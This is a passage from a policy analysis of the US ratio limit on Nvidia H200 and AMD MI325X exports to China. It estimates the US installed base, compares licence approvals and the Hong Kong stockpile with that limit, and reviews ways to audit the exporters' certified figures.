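AMD's figures are even less useful. AMD assigns sales to countries by the customer's billing address, and on that basis the United States accounted for $11.4 billion of its $34.6 billion in sales in 2025, or 33 percent. That percentage is not a reliable estimate of the US share of MI325X sales, because the total includes processors for personal computers and game consoles, and because billing addresses don't show where chips are installed. AMD attributes $4.3 billion to Singapore, for example, where a company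 may receive the bill for chips that it installs somewhere else.

In May 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that it would change its reporting again, dividing data-centre revenue into "Hyperscale", for the largest cloud and internet companies, and "ACIE", for other AI clouds, industry and enterprises. These categories do not show which chips customers bought or where they use them.

### US import statistics

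Imports meet 90 percent of American demand for semiconductors, according to a Commerce Department finding that Morgan Lewis (2026) cites. Nvidia's supply chain is mainly in Asia. If customs statistics identified the H200, an analyst could therefore estimate the US base from apparent consumption:

domestic shipments + imports − exports

With almost no domestic production, this is simply the number of H200s that entered the country minus the number that left.

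The statistics do not identify the H200, however. AI chips enter under broad tariff headings: 8471.50 for computer processing units, 8471.80 for other computer units and 8473.30 for computer parts. These headings also cover Blackwell systems, ordinary servers, graphics cards and circuit boards.

Import quantities do not give the number of chips, because the statistics count a server with eight H200s as one server and may count a board with the same eight chips as one part. Import values are not much more useful. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2023 that a complete H100 server cost about $34,000 per chip. At that price, $1 billion of imports would contain about 29,000 chips if all of it were such servers, but the statistics do not show what fraction was.

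A board may enter the US, leave for assembly abroad and return inside a server, so an analyst who doesn't subtract the export will count it twice. Since January 2026, the import figures have also included H200s that enter only for testing before they go to China.

### Customs codes from the semiconductor tariff

The 25 percent tariff of January 2026 created much more specific records. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) collects the tariff, and CBP's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) instructs importers to declare one of nine codes:

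| Code | Imports covered | Extra duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.01 | Chips within two narrow ranges of performance, and products that contain them | 25% |
| 9903.79.02 | Products under the same tariff headings but outside those ranges | None |
| 9903.79.03 | Products for US data centres with more than 100 megawatts of new AI load | None |
| 9903.79.04 to .09 | Products for other US uses: repairs, research, startups, consumer electronics, industry and the public sector | None |

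The codes separate chips for large US data centres from chips that incur the tariff. Their performance ranges are also narrow enough to identify the two relevant chips, the H200 and the MI325X. The range that fits the H200 module covers a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. The H200 module has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The H100's TPP is also in this range, but its bandwidth is too low. The other range fits the MI325X.

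Products outside the ranges have their own duty-free code, so the data-centre code should contain mainly H200s and MI325Xs. AMD has sold so few MI325Xs that the total under the data-centre code would be close to the number of H200s. These customs records would be the best outside evidence on US use if they went back far enough.

The codes begin on January 15, 2026, after Nvidia had made nearly all of its American H200 sales. In the previous quarter it sold about 23,000 Hoppers of both kinds to all customers, compared with an estimated US base of 1.7 million H200s. Analysts can use the codes to measure how much the base has grown since the rule took effect, but not how large it was at the start.

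There are smaller gaps as well. The H200 plug-in card has a TPP of about 13,360, which is below the range, so it enters under 9903.79.02 with everything else the tariff does not cover. Chips for smaller US data centres do not qualify for the data-centre code. Unless another exemption applies, they incur the tariff and enter under the same code as chips bound for China. An importer of complete servers declares servers rather than chips, so CBP would need to know how many chips each server contains.

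An outsider also needs totals by code. CBP's guidance explains how importers should file their entries but doesn't commit the agency to publishing such totals. A declaration at the border also doesn't prove where a chip ended up. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* notes that for other tariff exemptions based on use, CBP requires importers to keep and submit documents showing the actual use. Similar documents for AI chips would help an auditor, but only the government could see them.

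### Counting chips in known data centres

Analysts also use satellite images, company announcements and estimates of electrical capacity to find data centres and estimate how many chips each one contains. This directly measures where the chips are used, which data on revenue and headquarters do not.

Amazon's Trainium2 chip provides a rare test of this approach. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, relying heavily on evidence from data centres. In February Amazon said that it had just over 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8.

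A later version of Epoch AI's calculation shows how such errors arise. Two sites in Indiana and Mississippi, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, had about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To estimate the total, Epoch AI assumed that these sites had 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. The highest shares give a total of about 1.35 million, and the lowest give about 2.46 million. Most of that spread comes from chips outside the two sites.

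H200 shipments are harder to estimate than Trainium2 shipments because H200s belong to many companies and often share buildings with other Nvidia chips, while Trainium2 has one owner, one dominant user and two very large sites. Satellite images can show a building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the servers inside contain H100s or H200s.

A count of chips at known sites can still set a minimum for US shipments. If analysts could confirm 600,000 H200s in named American data centres, the US base would be at least 600,000 and the export ceiling at least 300,000, because chips at other US sites could only raise these figures.

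### Packaging and memory supply

The supply of components can put an upper bound on how many H200s Nvidia made. Each H200 needs six stacks of a fast memory called HBM3e, so 2 million H200s need 12 million stacks. Each H200 also needs advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. The H100 uses an older type of memory, so data on memory supply could in principle help distinguish H200 production from H100 production, which Nvidia's revenue cannot do.

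Other chips use the same components. Nvidia's B200 needs eight of the same memory stacks, according to IFP. If an analyst undercounts B200s by 300,000, the 2.4 million stacks left over look like another 400,000 H200s. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI325X also use this memory.

The public data are also partly circular. Epoch AI infers the number of chips from revenue, then calculates how much memory and packaging they must have used, and it acknowledges that any error in chip sales carries over into these figures. Comparing the figures with other analysts' estimates of total supply is still useful, and *AI chip components documentation* lists such checks among its purposes. The comparison could reveal an impossibly high sales estimate, but not a moderate error in the split between H100s and H200s.

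Production also differs from sales. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025 and made about 250,000 more in early 2026. If it had sold 2 million and held 700,000 in stock, an analyst who counted production would get 2.7 million and overstate sales by 35 percent. Analysts also can't infer the US share from component supply, because it is a worldwide figure.

### The MI325X

AMD's MI325X is a small part of the total, but the estimate for it has a larger relative error. AMD reports one revenue figure for all its data-centre products, so Epoch AI has to estimate how much came from AI chips, how much of that came from the MI325X, and what customers paid for it.

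For the first half of 2025, Epoch AI's assumptions are:

| Input | January to March 2025 | April to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's AI chip revenue | $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion | $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion |
| MI325X share of that revenue | 5% to 20% | 15% to 40% |
| Price per MI325X | $10,000 to $20,000 | $10,000 to $20,000 |

The estimate for the half-year ranges from about 9,000 chips, using the lowest revenue and share and the highest price, to 86,000, using the highest revenue and share and the lowest price. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so the probable range is narrower, but still wide.

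IFP cites an Epoch AI figure of about 79,200 MI325Xs through late 2025. CNAS also uses Epoch AI data, and its figure works out to about 73,500 chips. If the true number is within a factor of 1.5 of 79,200 and the US share is between 60 and 90 percent, AMD could export between 16,000 and 53,000 chips. IFP's result is 29,600.

AMD's ceiling is low because its chip sold poorly in the US. Tom's Hardware's *Limited scalability of AMD's Instinct MI325X limits scale of its sales* reports SemiAnalysis' view that the chip arrived late and could not be used in the large rack-sized systems that buyers wanted. The export limit is a ratio of US sales, so AMD can ship far fewer chips to China than Nvidia can, even though AMD's chip is more powerful.

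### Combining the ranges

For the H200, the evidence supports a range of 1.5 million to 2.5 million chips sold. A US share of 60 to 90 percent allows generously for errors in the survey and in Nvidia's revenue by country. Together they give these export ceilings:

| H200s sold | 60% US share | 75% US share | 90% US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 450,000 | 562,500 | 675,000 |
| 2.0 million | 600,000 | 750,000 | 900,000 |
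| 2.5 million | 750,000 | 937,500 | 1,125,000 |

The highest ceiling is two and a half times the lowest. If all values within each range are equally likely and the two inputs are independent, 90% of results fall between about 535,000 and 1 million, with an average of 750,000. The CNAS estimate of 850,000 is in the upper half because CNAS used a US share near the top of the range.

The ceiling depends more on the number of H200s sold than on the US share. With the other input held at the middle of the table, raising sales from 1.5 million to 2.5 million raises the ceiling by 375,000, and raising the US share from 60 to 90 percent raises it by 300,000. If the values are again assumed to be equally likely, sales account for about 60 percent of the variance in the ceiling.

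The gap is probably larger than that, because the low end of the range for the US share is hard to justify. American companies provided 73 percent of Nvidia's revenue outside China in fiscal 2025. For the US share to be 60 percent, those companies would have had to send nearly a fifth of their chips abroad, and none of the chips that Taiwanese manufacturers bought could have gone to the United States. If the share is between 75 and 90 percent, the ceiling varies by only 150,000 chips when sales are 2 million.

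Since the total number of Hoppers is fairly well known, most of the uncertainty about sales comes from the split between H100s and H200s. Nvidia could remove that uncertainty by publishing the percentage of Hoppers that were H200s, without revealing customers or prices. An analyst who knew that exactly 2 million of the chips were H200s, and who used the narrower range for the US share, could put the ceiling between 750,000 and 900,000.

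All of these estimates stop at the end of 2025, but the US base includes shipments up to the date of each licence application. CNAS and IFP both expect the base to grow little after 2025, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. However, H200s already in data centres remained in demand, and IFP found that their typical rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later. If American customers had bought all 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock, the export ceiling would have risen by 350,000. There is no sign of purchases on that scale, but public figures do not rule out smaller ones.

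The uncertainty is large enough to matter for the licences that BIS has already granted. The total in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) is well inside the range of possible ceilings, so the actual ceiling could be above or below it.

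## Counting exports to China and comparing them with the limit

BIS has approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, and the ratio limit applies to each model separately. To check compliance, an outsider has to split that total by model and find out how many of the approved chips have left the United States. BIS publishes neither figure, but some of this information is available from a congressional committee, Nvidia's earnings and news reports from Hong Kong.

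### From the licence application to delivery

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia, so a chip bound for a data centre in Shenzhen must cross the Pacific twice to qualify for case-by-case review. Each step of the journey leaves a record.

| Step | Record | Who has it | Effect on the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Buyer, quantity requested, US shipments to date | Exporter, BIS | None |
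| Approval | Quantity licensed | Exporter, BIS | Reserves part of it |
| Entry into the US | Customs declaration and payment of the 25% tariff | Importer, customs agency | None |
| Laboratory test | Certificate of the chip's specifications | Laboratory, exporter, BIS | None |
| Export | Electronic filing with the licence number and quantity | Exporter, US government | Uses it up |
| Delivery | Receipts and Chinese customs records | Seller, buyer, Chinese customs | None, because the chip already counts |

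Chips count as exports only once they ship, but an approved licence should reserve part of the allowance until the exporter ships the chips or the licence expires. BIS licences normally last four years, so an unused approval can reserve part of the allowance for years. The BIS rule does not provide for such reservations, and BIS might not keep a running total that includes unused approvals.

Every shipment has to go through a laboratory, which would be a convenient place to count the chips. BIS requires the laboratory to confirm the chips' specifications, which it may do by testing a sample, but not to confirm how many chips there are. For example, a laboratory can test 50 chips from a batch of 5,000 and certify their performance without checking the size of the batch.

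The tariff provides a second count. If importers declare each H200 at $25,000, they pay $6,250 in duty on it, so 100,000 chips bound for China would produce $625 million in duty. The government could compare the number of chips that entered under the tariff with the number that left under licence. A large difference would mean that some chips had stayed in the country or that one of the records was wrong.

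### The licence records released in November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish information from Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history. The records list 21 applications for 3,444,160 chips. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 percent, and as of May 11 all 21 applications had the status "Approved, not shipped".

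| | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| **By chipmaker** | | |
| Nvidia | 579,868 | 66% |
| AMD | 300,000 | 34% |
| **By buyer** | | |
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | Under 1% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69% |

The approvals cover December 2025 through May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All 21 applications were approved, so BIS must have reduced the quantities instead of rejecting whole applications. It may have rejected other applications, since Inquisitr reported that a BIS spokesperson said Congress had also received information on denials.

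The ratio limit alone would have ruled out approving everything. Exports of 3,444,160 chips have a break-even base of almost 6.9 million, and Nvidia had sold only about 4.3 million Hopper chips of all kinds worldwide by the end of 2025. AMD's sales were too small to make up the difference.

These approvals can be mistaken for deliveries. Chris McGuire, the former US official who estimated the H200 ceiling at about 1 million, said that companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies had received over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on that list and together have 31 percent of the approvals, but the records do not show how many chips they received.

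Thirteen of the 21 applications are dated before BIS published the rule, so the companies filed them before they had to report their US shipments. The rule has no exemption for pending applications. To qualify for case-by-case review, these applicants would have had to add the US figure later or promise to certify it before exporting. It is not public which they did.

The early dates make the approvals easier to compare with outside estimates of Nvidia's and AMD's sales. For these 13 applications, the US base ends by mid-January 2026, almost the same time as the estimates do.

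### The limit of 75,000 chips per customer

Officials also discussed limiting how many chips each Chinese company could buy, a limit the January rule does not include. Hawkins and King reported in March 2026 that the administration was considering 75,000 per company, with H200s and AMD's equivalent chips counting toward the same total (*US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer*). That is enough chips for a mid-size data centre of roughly 100 megawatts, but less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted.

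The limit probably took effect in some form. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site and so a weak source, says Reuters reported in May that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 chips. The committee's records are better evidence. Alibaba's approvals come to exactly 75,000, and AMD's total of 300,000 is four times that number.

Tencent's 150,000 chips would exceed a limit of 75,000 per corporate group. BIS may have given Tencent and a subsidiary 75,000 each, or it may have applied the limit separately to Nvidia and AMD chips, which would be looser than the March proposal. In August, James gave a third figure for the allowance, up to 100,000 per company.

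A limit per customer is much easier to check than the ratio limit, because BIS needs only its own licence records. But it doesn't keep a chipmaker within the ratio. Ten buyers with allowances of 75,000 chips each could import 750,000 in total. For AMD, even one buyer's full allowance would exceed the estimated ceiling for all its MI325X exports, which is between 16,000 and 53,000 chips.

Hawkins and King also reported an overall limit of one million H200s, which Trump's team had set earlier in the process. If officials calculated this limit as half of Nvidia's US shipments, they believed those shipments totaled about 2 million H200s, which is near the top of the outside estimates. However, one million is a round number, and officials may have negotiated it without reference to US sales. Hawkins and King describe it as far below what Nvidia had originally proposed and above what many officials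 wanted.

### The break-even test

The break-even test calculates how large the US base would have to be for the exporter to ship all the chips that BIS approved. Under a 50 percent limit, the base would have to be twice the number approved.

| | Chips approved | Break-even base | Estimated US base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 579,868 | 1,159,736 | 900,000 to 2.25 million |
| AMD MI325X | 300,000 | 600,000 | 32,000 to 107,000 |

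Nvidia is probably within the limit. If it sold 2 million H200s, at least 58 percent would need to have gone to American users, and every published estimate of the US share is well above that. If it sold only 1.5 million, the US share would need to be at least 77 percent, which is possible but not certain. If we again assume that all values in the earlier ranges are equally likely, the chance that Nvidia's US base is large enough is about 89 percent.

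The exports BIS approved for AMD far exceed the limit. CNAS estimated that the MI325Xs sold worldwide had the computing power of about 97,000 H200s, and IFP's estimate is only slightly higher. Even if all 79,200 chips in IFP's estimate had gone to American users, AMD could export only 39,600, less than one-seventh of the number BIS approved.

### Possible explanations for AMD's approvals

Inquisitr, describing the committee's release, names the MI325X, but the 300,000 chips could be a different model. Zuhair reported in *AMD “Surprisingly” Receives Export Licenses for China-Specific Instinct MI308 AI Chips* that AMD had already received licences for the MI308, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. If some of the chips were MI308s, the ratio would look even worse, because AMD would have few American sales of that model to count. BIS would have had to license them outside the January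 policy, where the ratio limit does not apply.

AMD may also have sold many more MI325Xs in early 2026, but it would have needed to sell more than 500,000 to American customers in a few months to reach a base of 600,000. At $10,000 to $20,000 per chip, that is at least $5 billion in sales of an old model. AMD's revenue from all its AI chips was about $2.1 billion to $3 billion in the first half of 2025. These later sales also could not have counted toward any application from before mid-January.

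BIS may have accepted a broader US base than the regulation describes. AMD's older MI300X has the same computing power as the MI325X but less memory, and counting both as one commodity would increase the base. The regulation identifies a commodity partly by its memory, so the two chips should be counted separately.

Officials could instead have combined Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The MI325X is about a third more powerful than the H200, so AMD's 300,000 chips count as about 396,000 H200s, and all 879,868 approved chips count as about 976,000. That total is above CNAS's combined ceiling of about 890,000 H200s, although the unadjusted number of chips is very close to that ceiling. It is also just below the one million that Trump's team had set. Officials who cared mainly about the one-million limit could have approved all 21 applications without working out a ratio for AMD.

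The simplest explanation is that BIS approved the chips before it had evidence on the ratio, which the rule allows. AMD could then hold approvals for 300,000 chips, export 30,000 and stay within the limit. BIS could also have approved the applications despite the ratio.

The mismatch is therefore good evidence that AMD could not use all its approvals and comply with the ratio limit as written, unless outside estimates of its US sales are too low by a factor of at least five. It is not evidence of a breach, since the records show no exports as of May 11. AMD says it complies with US export law. Only AMD and the government know what US figure AMD reported, or whether it had reported one when BIS approved the applications.

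### Shipments before the halt

Nvidia's exports began slowly. In late February the company said it still had no data-centre revenue from China. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the first official confirmation of shipments when he appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, Legis1 reported. Nvidia had shipped very few chips by then. In August, China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent.

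Most of the known sales came in Nvidia's fiscal quarter ending October 25, when it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia did not disclose how many chips it sold, so an outsider has to estimate the number by dividing revenue by an average price. Epoch AI considers average prices of $25,000 to $32,000 plausible for Hopper chips in 2024, but no public source gives Nvidia's price to Chinese buyers in 2026.

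A Chinese procurement record gives a much higher price. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) reports that a university's October procurement result listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $62,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. That is a reseller's price in a market with few legal H200s, so Nvidia almost certainly received less, and the price can only be used to set a minimum on the number of chips.

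| Assumed price | Chips sold for $2.4 billion | Break-even base |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 96,000 | 192,000 |
| $32,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| $62,000 (Chinese resale price) | About 38,000 | About 77,000 |

A range of 75,000 to 96,000 chips fits other reporting. Reuters reported that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If eight to ten companies had done so, the total would be 80,000 to 100,000. The revenue may include servers or other equipment, in which case the number of chips would be lower.

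On these figures, Nvidia was far below the limit when it stopped shipping. Its break-even base was less than 200,000 chips, compared with an estimated US base of at least 900,000. The ratio limit probably had nothing to do with the halt. Beijing had been restricting H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included no licensed Hopper sales to China.

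### The chips in Hong Kong

The export count may be much higher than Nvidia's revenue suggests. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The export count includes Hong Kong, so it already includes any of these chips that came from the United States, even if no Chinese company has used them.

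If Nvidia's $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have sold for $4,000, less than a sixth of the lowest plausible price. That revenue therefore can't include most of the stock. Nvidia, a distributor or a server maker may still own the chips, or Nvidia may have recorded the sales in another quarter or under another category. The ratio limit depends on exports, regardless of who owns the chips or when the seller records the revenue.

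| Basis of the count | H200s exported | Break-even base | Chance that exports exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | 75,000 to 96,000 | 150,000 to 192,000 | Close to zero |
| Hong Kong stock only | 600,000 | 1.2 million | About 15% |
| Both, with no overlap | Up to 696,000 | 1.39 million | About 38% |

The percentages are rough because they rest on the same assumptions about H200 sales and the US share as before. Even so, the choice between revenue and physical chips changes the answer from certain compliance to a real possibility of a breach.

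The higher counts are open to doubt. The figure of 600,000 comes from anonymous sources, and Nvidia describes its shipments under the H200 programme as "limited". The figure is also slightly above the 579,868 Nvidia chips in the committee's records. Rounding could explain that difference, but a total of 696,000 would require approvals for at least 116,000 more chips after May. Without those approvals, Nvidia would have exceeded its licences, which BIS could establish without US sales data.

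Some of the stock may also have reached Hong Kong directly from factories or warehouses in Asia. The export count would not include those chips, but their sellers would have needed licences that BIS normally denies.

Tariff payments could help show whether the chips in Hong Kong took the legal route. If they did, CBP should have collected about $3.75 billion to $4.8 billion in duty, based on 600,000 H200s imported into the United States at $25,000 to $32,000 each. If it collected only $500 million to $800 million, most of the chips probably came another way.

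If Beijing never admits the stockpiled chips, their owners may return them to the United States or ask BIS for permission to sell them elsewhere. Under a literal reading of the rule, the chips would still count as exports because the exporter sent them to China. Subtracting chips that left again unused would make more sense, provided the exporter could prove it with customs records and serial numbers. Because this choice affects 600,000 chips, it could determine whether Nvidia has any room left under the limit.

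### Chips that had to stay outside the mainland

The Hong Kong stock probably explains James's report that most of each Chinese buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The report otherwise seems to conflict with US policy. Most early requests for H200 licences were for use overseas, including one from Alibaba for data centres in Malaysia, but the administration refused to allow that. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, told Congress in January that Chinese companies could not use the chip to build data centres abroad.

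The two accounts are compatible if the restriction came from Beijing and "outside the mainland" meant Hong Kong. James was describing import licences, which Chinese authorities granted case by case. A company could buy up to its American allowance, bring a small part of it into the mainland and leave the rest in Hong Kong. November reports of about 10,000 chips per company and 600,000 in storage fit that pattern.

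The export count depends heavily on where a company keeps the chips it doesn't bring into the mainland. If a company with an allowance of 100,000 chips brought 10,000 into the mainland and left the rest in Hong Kong, it would add 100,000 to the count. If the rest went to Malaysia, it would add only 10,000. The evidence favours Hong Kong as the location of these chips.

### Chips that the count misses

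Even an exact export count would not measure how many American chips Chinese companies can use. The largest legal gap is that these companies can rent chips outside China. Alibaba uses Nvidia hardware this way through Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian company, according to Hawkins and King. If Megaspeed bought 20,000 chips for a data centre in Malaysia and rented them all to Alibaba, the count of exports to China would not change. The November 2026 rule requires licences for some of these arrangements, but it does not add rented chips to the ratio.

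Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have bought chips outright. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that Commerce's suspension of the AI Diffusion Rule let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year, and that the department acknowledged this in May (FDD, 2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that other Trump officials disputed that the gap had ever existed. BIS's guidance of May 31 settled the rule for later sales, but any chips the subsidiaries had already bought for use abroad are not in the export count.

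The count also omits re-exports to China from other countries, although the presumption of denial should keep legal re-exports rare. Smugglers use similar routes without applying for licences, and their chips do not appear in any filing for exports to China.

Chinese companies have also obtained advanced chips that no American chipmaker sold. The House Select Committee on China says Huawei used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain millions of processor dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 for its Ascend AI chips. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. These dies add to China's computing power but don't affect the ratio, because the limit compares exports with US sales of the same commodity.

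Fraud in the licensing system can put chips in the wrong hands without making the export count inaccurate. Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, two companies that Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called suspected smuggling fronts. Reporters found that both had empty offices and connections to sanctioned companies. The committee said every application from Nvidia and AMD nevertheless rated the risk of diversion as "low". If Nvidia exported 5,000 chips to such a company in Hong Kong, the export count would include all 5,000, whoever ended up using them.

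Smuggling from the United States is worse for the ratio, because it can raise the limit. Suppose a front company in Texas buys 10,000 H200s, tells the seller it will use them there, and secretly sends them to China. The seller adds them to its US base, which allows it to export another 5,000 legally. China could then receive 15,000 chips, but the export count would include only 5,000.

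## Auditing the US figure that an exporter certifies

Suppose Nvidia certifies that it has shipped 1,700,000 H200s to American customers for use in the United States. BIS has approved 579,868 Nvidia chips for China, which requires a US base of at least 1,159,736. The certified figure could therefore be 540,264 chips too high and the approved exports would still be within the limit. The BIS official who receives the figure has to decide whether a larger error is plausible and how much work to put into ruling it out.

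The January rule requires the exporter to "supply evidence" on the ratio but does not specify what kind, and BIS may confirm certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". BIS does not seem to have expected much documentation. It estimated that the extra applications under the rule would take companies 28.3 hours a year in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies often produce such estimates by formula, but 17 minutes is too short to document the sales history of 1,700,000 chips.

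For a small audit, the available methods run roughly from cheapest to most expensive as follows:

| Method | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the exporter's sales ledger | No chip appears twice; models and dates fit | The exporter wrote the ledger |
| Tracing a sample through invoices and delivery records | The chips reached a US address | Papers may be missing or forged |
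| Matching customs and export filings | Imported servers arrived and did not leave again | Filings often describe servers, not chips |
| Asking buyers for their own counts | The chips went into US data centres | Two companies may report the same chip |
| Subpoenas and compulsory surveys | The same, from companies that would rather not answer | They take months |
| Video checks | The chips are at a site now | Staff can stage them |
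| Visits to data centres | The chips are at a site now and work | Dummy equipment; travel and staff |
| A chip registry with location checks | The location of many chips, repeatedly | It does not yet exist for the H200 |

CNAS called the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, but its reasons mostly concern users inside China and the supply of factory capacity. The US shipment figure is easier to check because American agencies can reach the chips, the buyers and most of the paperwork.

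An audit is also easier because an exporter that wants a higher limit has to add chips to its list, so every false entry is in the file that the official already holds. Arms inspectors, by contrast, usually have to look for things that a country has left off its list. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

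### The exporter's documents

The official should first ask for a ledger with one row per chip, giving the serial number, model, shipping date, direct customer, delivery address, any onward sale by a server maker, and the final data centre. Sampling is unnecessary because a computer can search all 1,700,000 rows, at almost no cost, for repeated serial numbers, H100s listed as H200s, refunded chips, foreign addresses and shipments after the application date.

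The ledger should also agree with the invoices behind the company's audited accounts. If Nvidia had invented 500,000 sales at $25,000 each, it would have to explain $12.5 billion of missing revenue. Fictitious sales are therefore unlikely. Errors are more likely to involve real chips recorded in the wrong category, such as chips that an American company installed in Finland.

Finding those errors requires following individual chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend tracing a random sample from the manufacturer to the final facility by comparing contracts, carriers' records and the receiving site's logs. They suggest that language models could do much of the reading, but rate the method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and hide behind complicated company structures.

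That rating is for chips sold abroad, where the last reseller may be a smuggler. For a chip in Virginia, forged papers would have to match the records of Nvidia, a carrier, a server maker and a cloud company. Documents therefore deserve more weight in an audit of the US base, except when the buyer is a small, unknown company.

### What the chipmaker knows

Nvidia's records are complete only for chips that it delivers directly to the company that will use them, and most chips pass through other companies first.

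| Route | What Nvidia's records show | Whose records fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to a cloud company's US site | Buyer, address and date | None needed, unless the chip moves later |
| Through a server maker in the US | The server maker and delivery date | The server maker's |
| Through a server maker in Taiwan | Delivery in Taiwan | The server maker's, plus the US customs entry |
| Through a distributor and a reseller | The distributor or the server maker before it | Those of every later seller |

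Avellar and Grunewald name only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describe the resellers as numerous small firms around the world. Distributors rarely sell directly to end customers. A chip sold through this channel may change hands three or four times before anyone uses it.

Nvidia now requires neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, to provide customer lists before it allocates chips to them, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. These lists come too late for most of the US base, which dates from before 2026. They also identify who rents the chips, which matters less for the ratio than where the chips are.

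An exporter can therefore certify a wrong figure in good faith. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's chief executive said he believed that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China (Huang, 2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* reports that he conceded at the same hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026). Both statements can be true, so an official should ask the exporter to mark which rows of the ledger are backed by a record from the final site and which rest on a customer's promise.

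The official may then be able to ignore the least reliable records. Suppose 1,400,000 rows have a receipt from a US data centre, and the other 300,000 end with a distributor. Even if all 300,000 are false, the US base is still 240,264 chips above the break-even base, so the official doesn't need to trace them.

### Customs entries and buyers' records

Unlike outside analysts, the government can see individual customs entries. If the ledger lists a chip that a Taiwanese company built into a server for Virginia, there should be an import entry from about the right week with the server maker's invoice attached. One entry can cover hundreds of servers, so one match may support thousands of rows in the ledger. For shipments that predate the January 2026 tariff codes, the official has to match by invoice, company and date.

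Export filings can help identify chips that the ledger should not include. Exporters must file shipment details electronically before goods leave the country, and BIS, the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection can all read these filings. Searching them for servers with H200s would find chips that American manufacturers sent to foreign customers. It would not find smuggled chips, because smugglers lie on the form or do not file one.

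Buyers' records are better evidence than either, because buyers have their own reasons to count accurately. A cloud company insures its chips, depreciates them in its accounts and, in places such as Loudoun County, Virginia, pays local tax on them. It gains nothing from a higher limit on Nvidia's exports. It may still hesitate to contradict a supplier whose scarce chips it needs, so BIS should ask for its count without telling it what Nvidia reported.

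This approach is efficient because a few large companies own most AI chips. If the eight largest buyers confirmed that they had received 1,200,000 H200s at US sites, those chips alone would exceed the break-even base, and the remaining 500,000 would not need to be checked.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the same kind of bookkeeping for a treaty that would halt some AI development. Governments would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server makers and compare them with the computing clusters that owners declare. Nobody has tried this at national scale. On a smaller scale, for *Covert Compute*, a report by the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three routes by which restricted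 Nvidia chips probably reach China. Such searches can expose particular false entries in a ledger but cannot produce a total.

### Powers to demand records and run surveys

BIS can get much of this evidence by asking the applicant, because an applicant that supplies none has not met the conditions for case-by-case review. It can also write record-keeping duties into a licence, but these bind the exporter and not its American customers, which have not applied for a licence.

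BIS has stronger tools for other companies. The Export Control Reform Act lets it inspect the books of people subject to the controls and issue subpoenas. Export regulations also authorise BIS to review shipping documents, though Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically it does so.

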